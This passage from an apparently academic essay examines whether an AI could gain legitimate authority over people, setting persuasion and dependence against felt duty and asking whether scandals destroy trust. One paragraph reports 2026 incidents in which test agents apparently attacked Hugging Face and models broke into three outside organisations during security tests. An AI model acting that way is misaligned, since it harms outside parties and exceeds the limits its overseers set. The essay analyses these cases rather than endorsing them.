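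How people come to hold a belief does not determine its effects. Schools teach children to respect courts and parliaments, and people who learned this respect at school still act on it decades later without further argument. People need persuading to accept an authority, but afterwards the authority can give instructions without arguing for each one. Beetham would deny that power based on successful publicity is legitimate. This is a serious objection to calling an AI's power legitimate, but a weaker objection to the claim that people's belief in its legitimacy would give it power.

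It is less certain whether the belief would last. The policy opinions in Hackenburg's experiments had mostly reverted within ten months. If belief in an AI's authority faded as quickly, the AI would need to renew it constantly, and its power would be hard to distinguish from persuasion. Beliefs about courts last partly because ceremonies, news reports and other people's behaviour reinforce them in daily life. Researchers could find out which kind of belief an AI had produced by stopping the campaign in its favour and checking whether people still obeyed the AI a year later.

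### Whether compliance is only dependence

People follow many automated systems because they have no practical alternative. Lazar writes that people have "automatically accepted" the power of such systems, and *The Digital Gorilla* describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI until removing it would be very disruptive. Someone who formats her job application to suit a screening program is adapting to an obstacle, and she may think the program should not be judging her at all.

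In the water example, suppose the same AI also supplies weather forecasts and sells the farmers' crops, and that a farmer who ignores its orders loses these services. If the loss is worth 3 to her, it raises compliance from 20 to 50 per cent, just as a felt duty worth 3 would. Counting how many pumps were off would not distinguish dependence from duty. But if a rival offered the same services, compliance that rested on dependence would drop back to 20 per cent, while compliance that rested on duty would stay at 50 per cent.

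Many people depended on social media platforms without seeing the companies' power over them as legitimate. Abiri argues that platforms made it far easier for people to publish and organise, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. The companies tried to answer with procedures. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court and publishes reasoned decisions about which posts should stay online. Abiri thinks such a body can make a company's moderation more acceptable but cannot explain why the company should have this power at all.

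The objection therefore describes much present-day compliance with AI well, but it doesn't show that compliance could never have another basis. Dependence and legitimacy can also occur together. Citizens depend on their state for roads and police and may still believe it has a right to tax them. Dependence could even make legitimacy harder to win, because people who cannot leave have more reason to ask who gave the system its position.

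### Whether a scandal would end it

*The Digital Gorilla* argues that one prominent failure can destroy trust in an AI system, while governments and companies often survive such failures. Human institutions can explain themselves, apologise, reform and change their leaders, but an AI depends on people outside it to repair its reputation. Besides England's 2020 exam grades, the paper cites a British system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

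The cases support this argument less than they seem to. According to the paper itself, the British government paused only parts of the welfare system and kept the underlying approach, so the system survived the scandal. Amazon lost confidence in its own hiring tool, which tells us little about whether applicants had ever accepted it. The exam grades were withdrawn within days, but pupils had never regarded the formula as a rightful judge, so they had no such belief to lose.

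More serious incidents came in 2026, when OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. These differ from errors of accuracy because, in Weber's account, followers owe an official obedience only within the limits of the office. An AI that makes a poor decision within its limits may be forgiven, as judges are, but one that goes beyond them gives people a reason to doubt that it could hold an office at all. The agents had no authority over the public, so they had no legitimacy to lose. The incidents are more likely to make people reluctant to grant it.

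Engel observes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and that openness can speed up the damage by making occasional mistakes widely known. In the water example, a scandal that wiped out the felt duty would cut compliance from 50 to 20 per cent overnight. The council could restore it only by raising the chance of detection to 25 per cent, which would take time and money in the middle of a drought. The collapse would matter because the duty had been producing obedience that the inspectors could not, so legitimacy can be fragile and still be a separate source of power. But its fragility weakens the idea that legitimacy would protect an AI from the effects of its mistakes.

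How far an AI's authority could recover after a failure would depend on what people had respected. If farmers had accepted the district's right to share out water, the council could keep most of their goodwill by replacing the faulty system and letting them challenge past orders. If they had believed in that particular AI, its successor would have to earn the same belief.
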